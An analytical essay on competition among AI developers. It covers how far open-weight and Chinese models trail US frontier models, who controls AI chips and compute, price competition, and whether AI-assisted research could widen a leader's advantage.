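The four-month figure is probably too low. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date when the best model in the world wasn't significantly better. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the statistical resamplings. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. Tuning to public benchmarks probably makes open-weight models look even closer to the lead than they are.

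How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the leading American models depends heavily on the choice of test. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. It scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages. Over all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

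Percentages can make the race look closer than it is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at around 3%, the lowest on record. The following month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a few points near the top of a test can represent many months of work.

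These lags are about as long as a shortage of compute would produce. If effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year, as in the MIT simulation, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level in about ten months. If copying and distillation reduce the effective gap to threefold, it takes about five months. The delay stays the same as long as the ratio between them does, so the follower never takes the lead.

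### Reaching a level and being first

Models that anyone can download soon match the abilities of earlier leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, was about as capable overall in June 2026 as GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from the previous December.

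First place has spread much less. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. In September 2026 the top three models on the index were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from two companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American developers at the frontier, compared with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

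A follower can still come first on a particular task. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, overtook Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web interfaces, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). But scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself chose.

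Counts of large models show the same split between reaching a level and being first. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), researchers projected how many notable models would pass a fixed amount of training compute, and how many would come within a factor of ten of the largest run. They extended past trends in spending, chip prices and the number of models released, then varied the assumptions:

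| Projection | Low scenario | Middle scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Models released in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. In the middle scenario, more than 200 others pass that threshold within five years. The largest training run grows about 2,000-fold over the same period, so a model that barely passes the threshold in 2030 would be far below the frontier. The number of models close to the largest run grows by only 11% a year.

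These are projections from May 2025, and in the high scenario a fairly large number of models would be near the frontier. The researchers describe the historical trend in near-frontier models as weak, so the last row is the least certain. That row is also the most relevant to whether the lead stays with a few companies.

### Owning chips is different from leading

The leading developers don't control most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of that capacity. Even with xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably below half.

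The top two companies' share of the world's compute could rise quickly. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips, so they would lose much of the advantage of outgrowing everyone else, but they would also leave few chips for others. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

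The companies that own the most chips don't always have the best models. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and was still trying to catch up. Google owned about a quarter, but it also needs chips for its cloud customers and other products, so it isn't clear that its DeepMind laboratory had more computing power available than OpenAI.

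In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of the Colossus 1 data center, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX owns xAI, which built both data centers in Memphis to train Grok. The $15 billion is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. If the full amount paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 per chip-hour, nearly three times the $2 in the earlier examples. The true rate is lower because the deal also covers part of Colossus 2, but Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

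xAI hasn't given up, since it plans to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. But the deal shows how a lead can sustain itself even when others own the hardware. A company whose models are in demand can earn more from each chip, so it can outbid the owner's own laboratory for the use of them. The arrangement also leaves Anthropic dependent on a competitor. Korinek and Vipra raised a similar worry in 2024 about Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and was developing rival models of its own.

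### Competing on price

A developer can make money without the best model if it can offer last year's abilities cheaply. CAISI compared the costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and price. It counted the full cost of solving each task, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

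This kind of competition limits what the leaders can charge for ordinary work. If most customers decided that a model eight months behind was good enough, the leaders would lose the revenue that pays for their next models, and the case for lasting concentration would be much weaker.

So far that hasn't happened. Epoch AI attributes much of the growth in 2026 to coding and other work by AI agents, where demand for the best models rose very fast. Demand for open-weight models may be surging too. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, several of the most popular models are Chinese. That is weak evidence about the whole market, because most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. Cheap and expensive models can both gain customers while the market grows this fast, so a slowdown will be a better test.

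### AI that does AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop that could undermine the assumption, made so far, that leaders and followers improve at similar rates. A laboratory with better models can use them to develop the next ones faster, which increases its advantage with each round. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader could pull so far ahead that it dominates the market.

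Suppose a follower is six months behind, and AI assistance doubles the leader's speed but not the follower's. Six months later, the follower has reached the leader's old position, but the leader has made what used to be a year's progress, so the gap has grown from six months to a year at the follower's pace.

A company with ten times the chips can also run ten times as many copies of an AI researcher. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard that could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same. In April 2026 it judged the benefit noticeable but not yet decisive. By October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. This figure doesn't measure how much faster the researchers make discoveries.

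Followers can buy AI assistance too, as long as the leaders sell their best models. To weaken the loop, Korinek and Vipra suggest guaranteeing outsiders quick access to those models and requiring companies to share research results. Both measures would carry safety risks if the models or methods were dangerous.

The lags don't yet show the leading companies pulling far ahead. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025, and by only four in early 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that their lag had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7. But these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. If a company used an unreleased model to speed up its own research, its lead could grow for some time before these comparisons showed it.
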